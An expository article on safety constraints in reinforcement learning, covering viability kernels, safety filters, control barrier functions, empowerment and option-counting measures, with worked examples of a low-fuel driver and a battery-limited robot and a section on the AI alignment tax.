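# When safety constraints preserve future options instead of taxing capability

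## The claim that safety can keep an agent's choices open

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a robot or an AI system. A safety constraint is a rule that forbids an agent from taking certain actions or entering certain situations. For example, a warehouse robot must not hit a shelf, and a pilot must not let the aircraft stall. There are two common views of how such a rule affects the agent's performance.

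In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) dispute what they report as the common view in reinforcement learning, that safety comes at the expense of performance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. On the common view, a safety constraint only takes actions away. Anything the agent can do under the constraint it could also do without it, so the constraint can lower the best achievable result or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

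In the second picture, the effect of a safety rule depends on which actions it removes. Some actions leave the agent able to do little or nothing afterwards. For example, a delivery robot that falls down a stairwell can't deliver any more parcels. A rule that keeps the robot away from the edge removes a few movements now but protects its later deliveries, so a robot with a long working life ahead may lose nothing by following it.

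### Sequential decisions, and a driver with a low tank

Both pictures concern sequences of decisions, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process. In the textbook form given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the *state* is the situation of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does in that state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

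The agent tries to collect a large *return*, the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually weighted less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about a thousandth when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

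Suppose a driver is at a petrol station on a one-way desert road, ten stages from home, with enough fuel for three stages. The state consists of the car's position, its fuel and the time. The driver can drive on or fill up, which takes as long as driving one stage. A full tank is enough to get home. Each stage driven earns a reward of 1, and filling up earns 0.

The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never enter. For the driver, these are the states in which the car has run out of fuel before reaching home. A designer chooses this set, and it is an input to the mathematics. A state is *absorbing* if no action leads out of it. Nobody else uses the desert road, so a stranded car stays where it is and earns nothing more. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) model failure this way in *Safe Value Functions*, where a system that reaches the failure set drops into a sink and remains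 there. Home is also absorbing, because the journey ends there, so an absorbing state need not be bad.

Failure can also become certain before it happens. When the car is one stage past the station with fuel for two more, it still runs normally, but the driver can no longer get it home. In mathematics, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and the car is now outside it.

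Now suppose the driver has a rule never to leave the station without enough fuel to get home. How much the driver loses by following it depends on the case.

| Case | Return from driving on | Return from filling up first | Cost of the rule to the best driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.86 | 0 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Discount factor 0.9, and a truck brings fuel to a stranded car after one lost step | 6.13 | 5.86 | 0.27 |
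| Discount factor 0.9, and a customer pays a bonus of 20 for a parcel that arrives by the third step | 18.91 | 5.86 | 13.05 |

In the first case, a driver who cares only about the return fills up anyway, so the rule forbids nothing this driver wanted to do. An impatient driver, with a discount factor below about 0.69, would rather take three quick stages and get stuck. The truck makes failure reversible, which removes most of the reason for caution. In the last case, failure is still permanent, but the reward collected before it outweighs everything the driver gives up.

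### What is true in each picture

The inequality behind the first picture holds in all four cases. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $\Pi$ for the set of all policies and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for those that obey the constraint. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}}J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi),$$

because a search through fewer policies cannot turn up a better one. The second picture does not contradict this. It amounts to the claim that in many tasks the two sides are equal, since the best policy was a safe one to begin with. Where the left side is strictly smaller, the constraint is a *binding constraint*: it rules out every policy that would otherwise be best.

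The inequality concerns the best policies, and real agents seldom have those. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) contains a theorem about one given policy and what happens to its return behind a safety filter, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces those that would lead to unavoidable failure. If $\pi$ is the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that results from the filter, then

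$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;C\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\bar\delta},\qquad\text{where}\quad C=\gamma\sqrt{2}\,/\,(1-\gamma)^2.$$

The left side is the return that the filter costs.

The number $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any action can be better or worse than the policy's average choice in the same state. The number $\bar\delta$ limits how far the filter may shift the probabilities of actions in any state, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence becomes infinite if the filter substitutes an action that the original policy would never have taken, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The multiplier $C$ is about 127 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 14,000 with 0.99, so for a far-sighted agent the guarantee is of little use unless the filter barely alters the policy.

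The proof of the "Performance–Safety Trade-off" theorem limits how much a policy's return with the filter can differ from its return without it, in either direction. The title suggests that safety lowers performance, but the proof also allows the filter to raise a given policy's return by as much as it may lower it.

Keeping many actions available is a more demanding aim than staying out of the failure set. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a bonus, on top of the task's reward, for keeping their choice of action random. Under a safety constraint, such an agent can vary its behaviour only among actions that do not lead to failure, so it tends to avoid places where few of those actions remain. In a small grid world with a cliff, increasing the weight on this bonus moved the agent's most likely path away from the danger. The path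 became more robust to random disturbances of the agent's actions, but it also took longer to reach the target. An agent that is rewarded for keeping its options open can therefore earn less task reward, even where simply avoiding the cliff would not have reduced it.

### Three claims that need three arguments

People who say that an agent loses nothing overall by being safe may mean that a safety constraint has no downside, that it improves the results of an imperfect agent, or that safe agents beat unsafe ones. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

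A constraint does not reduce performance if the best attainable return is the same with and without it, which means the two sides of the inequality above are equal. An argument that this holds must use the task's rewards, dynamics and discount factor to show that no path into failure yields a higher return than the best path that avoids it.

The main theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns an agent that trains and later works behind a least-restrictive filter, which changes an action only if it would leave the viability kernel. They prove that if the agent's learning method converges to the best behaviour available behind the filter, the agent gets the same return as the best safe policy. Enforcing the constraint with this kind of filter therefore adds no further loss, but the constraint itself can still reduce the return. In the case of the customer's bonus, the best safe policy earns 5.86,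 while a driver without the rule earns 18.91.

The claim about imperfect agents is that a constraint can help them by stopping them from acting on their mistakes. A driver who misreads the fuel gauge and would have driven on gets 5.86 under the rule instead of 2.71, although the rule doesn't help a driver who reads the gauge correctly. A constraint can help an imperfect agent even where it would lower a competent agent's return. In the bonus case, the rule would lower a competent driver's return by 13.05, but it more than doubles the return of a driver who has loaded the wrong parcel and so won't receive the bonus.

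Oh and colleagues provide some experimental evidence. They trained a simulated car on two tasks, with and without a safety filter, five times for each method. In the first task, the car earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre before allowing an action. With this filter, the car never touched the wall, learned faster than it did without a filter, and finished with a significantly higher return. In the second task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and it finished with about the same performance with or without a filter.

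According to the researchers, speed on the circle pushes a car towards the wall, so an unfiltered learner spends much of its training crashing, whereas the shortest way to the goal often misses the pillars anyway. The inequality supports this. Everything the filtered car did was also open to the unfiltered one, so the gap on the circle must come from imperfect learning and not from a better optimum. The unfiltered learner also had a reason to be careful, since a crash ended its run and cut off further reward. On this evidence, a constraint helps when it blocks errors the agent would otherwise have made. The researchers also had to train the filter beforehand, and a comparison of returns leaves out that effort.

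The claim that safe agents win is about competition, and neither of the other two claims implies it. Suppose two drivers on the desert road both have a discount factor of 0.9, and one fills up while the other drives on. At that discount factor, the safety rule doesn't lower the return a driver can achieve. Yet after three steps the careless driver has covered three stages and the careful one only two. They draw level at the fourth step, and the careful driver leads from the fifth step on. A customer who awards a contract after the third step would therefore pick the careless driver, who will soon fall behind. Anyone arguing that safe agents win has to establish when the contest is decided, who judges it, and whether failures harm the agent that caused them, since a careless firm whose accidents hurt only bystanders can keep competing.

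### Why the cost of safety matters for AI

The *alignment tax*, or safety tax, is the performance lost, or the extra effort or time needed, to have an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. "Aligned" means roughly that the system acts as people intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it eliminates all performance, developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI.

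Between the extremes, people tend to skip safety measures that reduce performance. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. He thinks even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch models. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions, some of which hindered legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

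The pressure has since grown along with spending on AI. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn that back. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) covers an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That fits Leike's account, though a company can drop a protocol for reasons other than lost performance. In September 2026, however, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slowing development and putting safety before growth, even at a cost, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. This is a counterexample in what the laboratories say, but they have yet to act on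 it.

If some safety measures cost nothing or are profitable, their adoption depends much less on such resolve. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses the term "alignment windfalls" for strategies that serve the public in the long run and also benefit the company in the short term, and recommends looking for more of them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests applying expensive checks only to the few actions that could be catastrophic. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much as usual, the whole system costs about 10 per cent more. By Leike's estimate, that might still be too much in a competitive market. The saving also depends on knowing beforehand which actions are dangerous. The driver's case suggests why that is hard, since the fatal choice comes at the station, three stages before the tank runs dry.

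## The viability kernel: where failure can still be avoided

To forbid only fatal choices, such as leaving the petrol station with a low tank, a designer needs to know which states still allow the agent to avoid failure. Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem.

The founding theorem of viability theory dates from 1942, when the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a continuously moving system can remain inside a given set. According to *Viability Theorems for Ordinary and Stochastic Differential Equations*, the first chapter of Jean-Pierre Aubin's book *Viability Theory* (1991), mathematicians forgot the theorem, then rediscovered it at least fourteen times up to 1968. In *Infinite Time Reachability* (1972), Bertsekas studied the same problem for systems that move in discrete steps and already gave the main algorithm.

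*Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates the start of the theory proper to 1976 and describes it as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance stands for the different ways a system may develop, and necessity for the limits it must never cross. *Viability Theory* serves as a second edition of Aubin's earlier book and applies the theory to problems such as landing an aircraft and managing renewable resources.

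### Not failed yet, and still viable

Suppose for now that the dynamics leave nothing to chance, so that action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $f(s,a)$. If $F$ is the failure set, the viability kernel is

$$\mathcal V=\{\,s_0\notin F:\ \text{some actions } a_0,a_1,\dots\ \text{give}\ s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)\notin F\ \text{for all } t\ge 0\,\}.$$

*VBOC* (2023) uses a formula of this kind for a robot arm. The formula does not include rewards, so two agents with opposite goals have the same kernel if they share the same dynamics, actions and failure set.

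*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) defines the same set without referring to an endless future. It defines the kernel as the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an action that leads back into the set. An agent that starts in such a set can stay there by always choosing such an action. Conversely, every state on an endless safe path has an action that leads to the next state on the path, so all of these states belong to the kernel.

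A *viable action* is one that leaves the agent inside the kernel. Massiani and his co-authors point out that choosing only viable actions is necessary and sufficient for safety. It is necessary because any other action leads to a state from which the agent must eventually fail, and sufficient because a viable action always leads to a state where another one is available. An agent that knows the kernel can therefore check one action at a time instead of planning the whole future.

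Without the viability kernel, a check that the next step is safe can still let an agent enter a state from which it cannot avoid failing later. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, distinguish the states in which an agent can avoid failing immediately from the smaller set in which it can avoid failing altogether. Checking a few more steps may not be enough either. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car that must brake before an obstacle, with a controller that planned five steps ahead and checked those steps for collisions. The controller braked too late because the collision initially lay beyond those five steps. By the fourth step it was doing all it could to avoid a collision, but the brakes could no longer prevent one.

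### A robot with a battery of six

The kernel is easy to calculate in a small example. A robot moves along a line that begins at its dock and ends six places away. At each step it can move one place in either direction or wait. Its battery holds six units. Each move uses one unit, as does waiting anywhere except the dock, where the battery refills at once. If the battery is empty anywhere else, the robot has failed permanently.

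The state consists of the distance $d$ from the dock and the charge $b$. If the charge is at least the distance, the robot can get home, since each step home lowers both numbers by one. If the charge is smaller, the robot cannot get home, because every step lowers the charge by one and the distance by at most one. The kernel is therefore the set of states with $b\ge d$.

A robot that sets out with a full battery has three units left after three steps and needs all three to get back, so distance 3 is the farthest it can safely go. At distance 4 with charge 2, it still moves normally, but it will run out of power before it reaches the dock. The kernel also contains states farther out, such as distance 5 with charge 5, but the robot can be in one of them only if somebody carried it there.

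The difference $b-d$ is the robot's slack. A step outwards uses two units of slack, waiting uses one and a step home uses none. At distance 2 with charge 4, all three actions are viable. If the robot waits once, moving outwards is no longer viable, and if it waits again, it has to go home.

### The algorithm, and how long a doomed agent lasts

In this example a short argument gives the kernel. For other systems, researchers use an algorithm that starts from all non-failed states and repeatedly removes those with no action that stays in the set:

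$$K_0=\text{all states outside } F,\qquad K_{n+1}=\{\,s\in K_n:\ f(s,a)\in K_n\ \text{for some action } a\,\}.$$

The algorithm stops after finitely many passes if the number of states is finite (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993, *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*). For the robot, the table gives the lowest charge that remains in the set at each distance.

| Pass | States removed | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Distance 6 |
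|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first pass removes the states with one unit of charge at distance 2 or more, since the battery will be empty after the next step and the robot won't be home. The second pass removes the states with two units of charge at distance 3 or more. A robot in one of these survives the next step, but every action takes it to a state that the first pass removed. A sixth pass removes nothing, and 22 of the 37 non-failed states remain.

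The passes also show how long an agent outside the kernel can last. If the first pass removes a state, every action in that state leads to failure on the next step. If the second pass removes it, every action leads either to failure or to a state from which the agent fails one step later. In general, an agent in a state that pass $n$ removes must fail within $n$ steps, whatever it does. Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so in a deterministic system with $N$ non-failed states, an agent outside the kernel fails within $N$ steps.

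With infinitely many states, there may be no such limit. For example, an agent might have to start by setting a timer to a whole number of steps of its choice, and fail when the timer runs out. It can survive for any given number of steps, so no pass removes its starting state, but it can't survive forever. Bertsekas constructed examples with this problem and proved that a compactness condition rules it out. In many practical cases, it is enough for the dynamics to be continuous and for the sets of allowed states and actions to be closed and bounded.

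Stopping the algorithm early is risky for a similar reason. After $k$ passes, the set contains every state from which the agent can survive $k$ more steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this set the viability kernel until time $k$. It is generally larger than the true kernel. After two passes, for example, the table still includes a robot at distance 6 with charge 3. A designer who can't finish the calculation can instead look for a smaller set in which every state has an action that stays in the set. Any such set lies inside the kernel. For the battery robot, the dock and all states with at least one unit of slack form such a set.

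### Continuous time and the cost of a grid

In continuous time there is no next state to check, so Nagumo's theorem looks at the edge of the set. Take a system without choices that moves at velocity $f(x)$ when it is at $x$, and let $K$ be a closed set. If $f$ is continuous, the system can stay in $K$ from every starting point in it, at least for a while, exactly when the velocity at every point on the edge runs along the edge or points inwards. If $K$ is also bounded, the system can stay there for ever. Aubin's chapter states the condition precisely as

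$$\liminf_{h\to 0^+}\ \frac{d_K\big(x+h\,f(x)\big)}{h}=0,$$

where $d_K$ is the distance to $K$. It means that there are arbitrarily short times $h$ after which a straight move at velocity $f(x)$ ends inside $K$, or outside it by a distance that is negligible compared with $h$.

Under some regularity conditions, an agent that can choose its action can stay inside the set if it has at least one suitable velocity at each point on the edge. The battery robot has one when its charge equals its distance from home. On the way home both numbers fall at the same rate, so the robot moves along the edge of its kernel.

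Researchers usually compute a kernel for continuous states by replacing the states with a grid of points. Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Approximation of the viability kernel*, proved that kernels computed for discrete time steps approach the continuous-time kernel as the steps shrink, provided the dynamics are sufficiently regular. Any actual grid can still lead to safe states being left out of the kernel or unsafe ones being included. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard grid methods may classify unsafe states as safe.

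The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 values for each quantity, four quantities need 100 million points and thirteen need $10^{26}$. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) computed the kernel for a miniature race car that had to stay on its track. They simplified the car's state to four quantities: two for position, one for direction and one for mode of driving. Their finer grid had about 157 million points, and the calculation took twelve hours. Only about 35 per cent of the on-track grid points belonged to the kernel. From the rest, according to the model, the car would eventually leave the track whatever it did.

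Those hours of preparation made the car faster in simulation. A planner that looked only three short moves ahead averaged 8.77 seconds a lap without the kernel and 8.39 seconds with it, and the kernel also reduced the number of time steps it spent off the track. Without the kernel, the fastest short route often led to a state from which the car could not stay on the track. With it, the planner could discard such routes early, which cut its median planning time from 44 milliseconds to less than one. The improvement therefore shows how a constraint can help an imperfect agent, in this case one that doesn't look far ahead.

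A designer may not need the whole kernel. Massiani and colleagues show that a constraint for one controller need only allow the best viable action in each state and exclude any unviable actions the controller would prefer to that one. They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with a single state variable. After 196 samples, the learned constraint left out 43 per cent of the viable state–action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best viable ones by an average of only 2 per cent of the action range. The agent failed four times while learning, so this method suits systems that can be restarted after a failure. When the controller chose actions at random, nearly all the viable pairs mattered.

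### Invariant sets, safety values and barriers

The invariant set is the closest of several ideas that resemble the viability kernel. Aubin's chapter distinguishes viability, where at least one possible course of events stays in a set, from invariance, where all of them do. The *invariance kernel* is the largest set in which every policy is safe. It is empty for the battery robot, because from any starting point the robot can walk away from the dock until its battery runs out. But if the robot may take only viable actions, every policy still open to it keeps it in the viability kernel. Safety filters, which a later section covers, rely on this.

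Being in the kernel also doesn't guarantee that an agent's policy is safe. A battery robot that walks outwards until it has two units of charge left, then turns round, gets as far as distance 4 and is stranded on the way back. It eventually fails from every starting state, including all 22 in the kernel. Yang and colleagues define a policy's feasible region as the set of states from which that policy stays safe. In reinforcement learning, this region typically starts small and grows as training improves the policy.

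The kernel gives a yes or no for each state. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that calculates which states a system can reach or avoid, also gives a number. The designer first chooses a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failed states and zero or positive in all others. The *safety value function* is then the best achievable worst margin:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)\qquad\text{with } s_0=s.$$

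The safety value $V(s)$ depends only on the worst moment of the agent's future, unlike the usual value in reinforcement learning, which is expected return. The viability kernel is the set of states where $V(s)\ge 0$, which are exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a version for a finite time horizon with an adversarial disturbance.

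For the battery robot, let the margin be the charge minus one. At distance 3 with charge 5, the margin is 4. If the robot goes straight home, its margin falls to 2 just before it reaches the dock. No other policy keeps the margin above 2 the whole way, so the safety value is 2. Everywhere in the kernel outside the dock, the safety value equals the slack $b-d$.

The safety value can never exceed the present margin, since the present is one of the moments it takes into account. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) applies this to robots that must avoid obstacles. A robot may be some distance from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it because of its speed or direction. Derajić's neural networks learn only how much to subtract from the measured distance to account for this, so the predicted safe set never includes obstacles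 the robot has detected, whatever errors the networks make. He also developed a search method that trains the networks without a grid and handles systems with up to thirteen state variables.

A *control barrier function* is a test that a designer constructs so that a controller can check its actions quickly. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, the agent must have an action that satisfies

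$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1,$$

so $h$ may shrink from step to step but never drops below zero. The safe set of a valid barrier function always lies inside the viability kernel and may be much smaller.

The slack $b-d$ is a valid barrier function for the battery robot, and with $\alpha=1$ it allows exactly the viable actions. With $\alpha=0.5$, the robot may use at most half of its slack in one step. At distance 2 with charge 4, it is therefore not allowed to move outwards, although that action is viable. So a barrier function can forbid more than safety requires, even when its safe set is the whole kernel.

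The charge minus one would not be a valid barrier function, because it ignores the trip home. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) makes the same objection to barriers that depend only on the distance to an obstacle. Such barriers may accept states that later lead to a collision, and may interfere with motion that was never dangerous. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* describes barrier functions as attractive to use but hard to construct for general systems, which is why some researchers build them from safety values.

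### Disturbances, and kernels with nothing in them

Real systems are rarely deterministic. For systems with randomness, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a state stays in the set only if some action keeps every possible next state in the set. The algorithm is otherwise the same, and with finitely many states it still needs at most as many passes as there are states. Because the test for each action is stricter, the kernel can only shrink or stay the same.

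Suppose a headwind can make any of the battery robot's steps use two units of charge instead of one, and the robot stops where it is if it doesn't have enough charge for the next step. It now needs a charge of at least twice its distance from the dock to be certain of getting home. The farthest point it can safely visit from the dock drops from 3 to 1.

Now suppose the robot's wheels slip on one step in a hundred, so that it uses a unit of charge but doesn't move. Because the wheels could slip every time, the strict kernel shrinks to the dock alone, and an agent required to stay inside it would never leave the dock. Yet a robot at distance 1 with charge 5 fails to get home only if its wheels slip five times in a row, which happens once in ten billion attempts. The strict definition excludes this state just as it excludes states where failure is certain.

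The kernel also depends on whether the agent knows the disturbance before it acts. The definition Tsiokos uses requires a single action that works for every outcome. Liniger and Lygeros use a *discriminating kernel*, which lets the agent choose a different action for each disturbance. They treated the error of their grid as the disturbance, which guarantees that states between the grid points are safe too. On the finer grid, the discriminating kernel took more than four days to compute, compared with twelve hours for the ordinary kernel, and the average simulated lap was 0.02 seconds longer.

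A kernel can also be empty, meaning that every policy eventually fails from every state. Without its dock, the battery robot uses a unit of charge at every step, so the algorithm removes the states with charge 1, then those with charge 2, and so on until none are left after the sixth pass. Under the strict definition, the kernel is also empty for any agent that faces even a tiny unavoidable risk of failure at every step. A rule that permits only viable actions then forbids every action. A designer can instead require only survival for a fixed period or with a high probability. Aubin and colleagues also study how to restore viability by changing the dynamics or the constraints, which for the robot could mean putting back the dock.

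## What counts as having more options

A state in the viability kernel has at least one viable action, but may have only one. Away from its dock, the battery robot has three viable actions when its charge exceeds its distance by two or more, two when the difference is one, and one when the two are equal. On a trip to distance 3, it has three viable actions at distances 1 and 2 on the way out, but from distance 3 until it is back at the dock, its only viable action is to step towards home. A robot that turns round at distance 2 has three viable actions at every step outside the dock.

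A robot that only has to stay viable is therefore allowed to go to distance 3, but one that must always have at least two viable actions is not, even though the trip is safe. So a rule to keep options open can limit a robot more than a rule to stay viable. How much more depends on what counts as an option, and the definition differs between robotics, information theory and economics.

### Counting safe actions

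Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, score a state by its number of viable actions:

$$\Lambda(s)=\big|\{a:\ a\text{ is viable in }s\}\big|.$$

If the actions form a continuous range, such as the possible strengths of a motor, they use the length or volume of the viable part instead.

Their introductory example is a hovering spaceship that can fire its thrusters at two strengths or fall. Gravity is stronger near the ground, and from the lowest height the ship can't avoid a crash. At the next height up, its only viable action keeps it where it is, so it can never climb back to the other viable heights.

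The battery robot at distance 3 also scores 1, but it is much better off. Three steps later it is back at the dock with a full battery and can do everything it could do before. The score covers only the next action, so it doesn't distinguish a short delay from a permanent loss.

Heim and his co-authors also define a safe level set, which contains the states with more than $\lambda$ viable actions, and write that an agent can stay in such a set indefinitely. This is true for $\lambda=0$, where the set is the kernel, but not necessarily for larger values. For example, a robot that can't reverse and is at a junction of three narrow corridors has three viable actions now, but only one at every later step. A designer who wants a lasting guarantee can treat states with too few viable actions as failures and run the kernel algorithm again. If the battery robot must always have at least two viable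 actions, the states that remain are the dock and those with at least one unit of slack.

A learner can often infer where the safe region ends without crossing the edge, because the score usually shrinks towards it. In a simulation of a running robot, Heim and colleagues found nearly the whole safe region in 500 trials, 8 per cent of which ended in failure. The learner had to fail more often at one edge, where the score drops abruptly.

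### Counting what the agent might do

Adding up the scores (or their logarithms) along the agent's path looks further ahead, but a path can score well because a state on it has an extra action that leads somewhere with few options, even if the agent never takes that action. *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues' study of agents that earn a bonus for random behaviour, gives an example.

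They measure the randomness of the agent's own policy instead. The *entropy* of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action there, and highest if it takes all available actions equally often. The long-run entropy $S$ is the expected sum of these numbers over the agent's future, with the usual discount for later steps. A safe policy can choose only among viable actions, so

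$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\le \ln\Lambda(s).$$

For the battery robot away from its dock, this limit is 1.10 with three viable actions, 0.69 with two and 0 with one.

An agent that maximises long-run entropy favours viable actions that leave it more choice later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other reward, the battery robot at distance 2 with charge 4 would step towards home 59 per cent of the time, wait 31 per cent and step outwards 10 per cent. All three actions are safe, but after a step outwards the robot has no choice for its next three steps. It still occasionally steps outwards because ruling that out would leave it less choice now.

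Entropy still counts actions without regard to what they do. In one version of the grid world with a cliff, an agent that falls in stays there whichever of its four actions it takes. If it keeps choosing among them uniformly at random, it still collects the full entropy bonus of $\ln 4$ at every step. Only a separate penalty for falling makes the cliff unattractive.

### Counting outcomes

*Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by counting outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

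$$\mathfrak E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is its sensor reading afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, regardless of how it actually chooses them. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. At the bottom of the cliff there is only one, so empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, so they argue that an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid dying.

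The result depends on the sensor and on how far ahead one looks. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a definition in which the sensor selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Suppose the battery robot's sensor reads only its distance from the dock, and the horizon is two steps. From distance 2 with charge 4, the robot can end up at five distances, from 0 to 4, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. From distance 4 with charge 2, it can also end up at five distances, from 2 to 6, so its empowerment is the same, even though it will have run out of power by then wherever it is.

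It helps if the sensor also reads the charge and the horizon is extended to eight steps. The viable robot can then produce 22 outcomes, while the doomed one still has five. But empowerment counts all 22 as options, including six breakdowns and another six in which the robot still runs but can no longer get home.

It also counts outcomes that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a world in which a robot assistant decides what a person's actions affect. In one setting, the person can flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her four possible goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and she can reach whichever goal she has. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the useful setting gives her only 3.70. An assistant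 that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches and leave her unable to reach any goal. (Whether an AI system should preserve its own options or those of people is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment.

### Ranking sets of options by size

Economists have asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms permit only one ranking. Write $A\succ B$ if set $A$ offers more freedom than $B$, and $A\sim B$ if they offer the same. In the version that Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, present, the axioms are:

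- Sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves any choice: $\{x\}\sim\{y\}$.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}$.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

If a transitive ranking satisfies all three, then it ranks sets by the number of options in them and by nothing else.

To prove this, take four options $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first axiom gives $\{a\}\sim\{c\}$, and adding $b$ to both sides gives $\{a,b\}\sim\{b,c\}$. It also gives $\{b\}\sim\{d\}$, and adding $c$ gives $\{b,c\}\sim\{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\}\sim\{c,d\}$, and repeating these steps shows that any two sets of equal size tie. The second axiom gives $\{a,b\}\succ\{a\}$, and adding $c$ gives $\{a,b,c\}\succ\{a,c\}$. In this way, larger sets always rank above smaller ones.

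Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought counting was too naive. Near-duplicates, for example, are a problem for the third axiom. Suppose one commuter can go home only by train and another only by a blue bus. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If a red bus starts running on the same route as the blue one, the third axiom implies that they remain equally free, although only the first commuter has gained a real alternative.

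The economist Amartya Sen objected to the other two axioms with the example of a person who wants to walk home from the office. Someone who may only walk is surely better off than someone who may only hop on one leg, which contradicts the first axiom. And if she may already walk, permission to hop adds nothing to her freedom, which contradicts the second.

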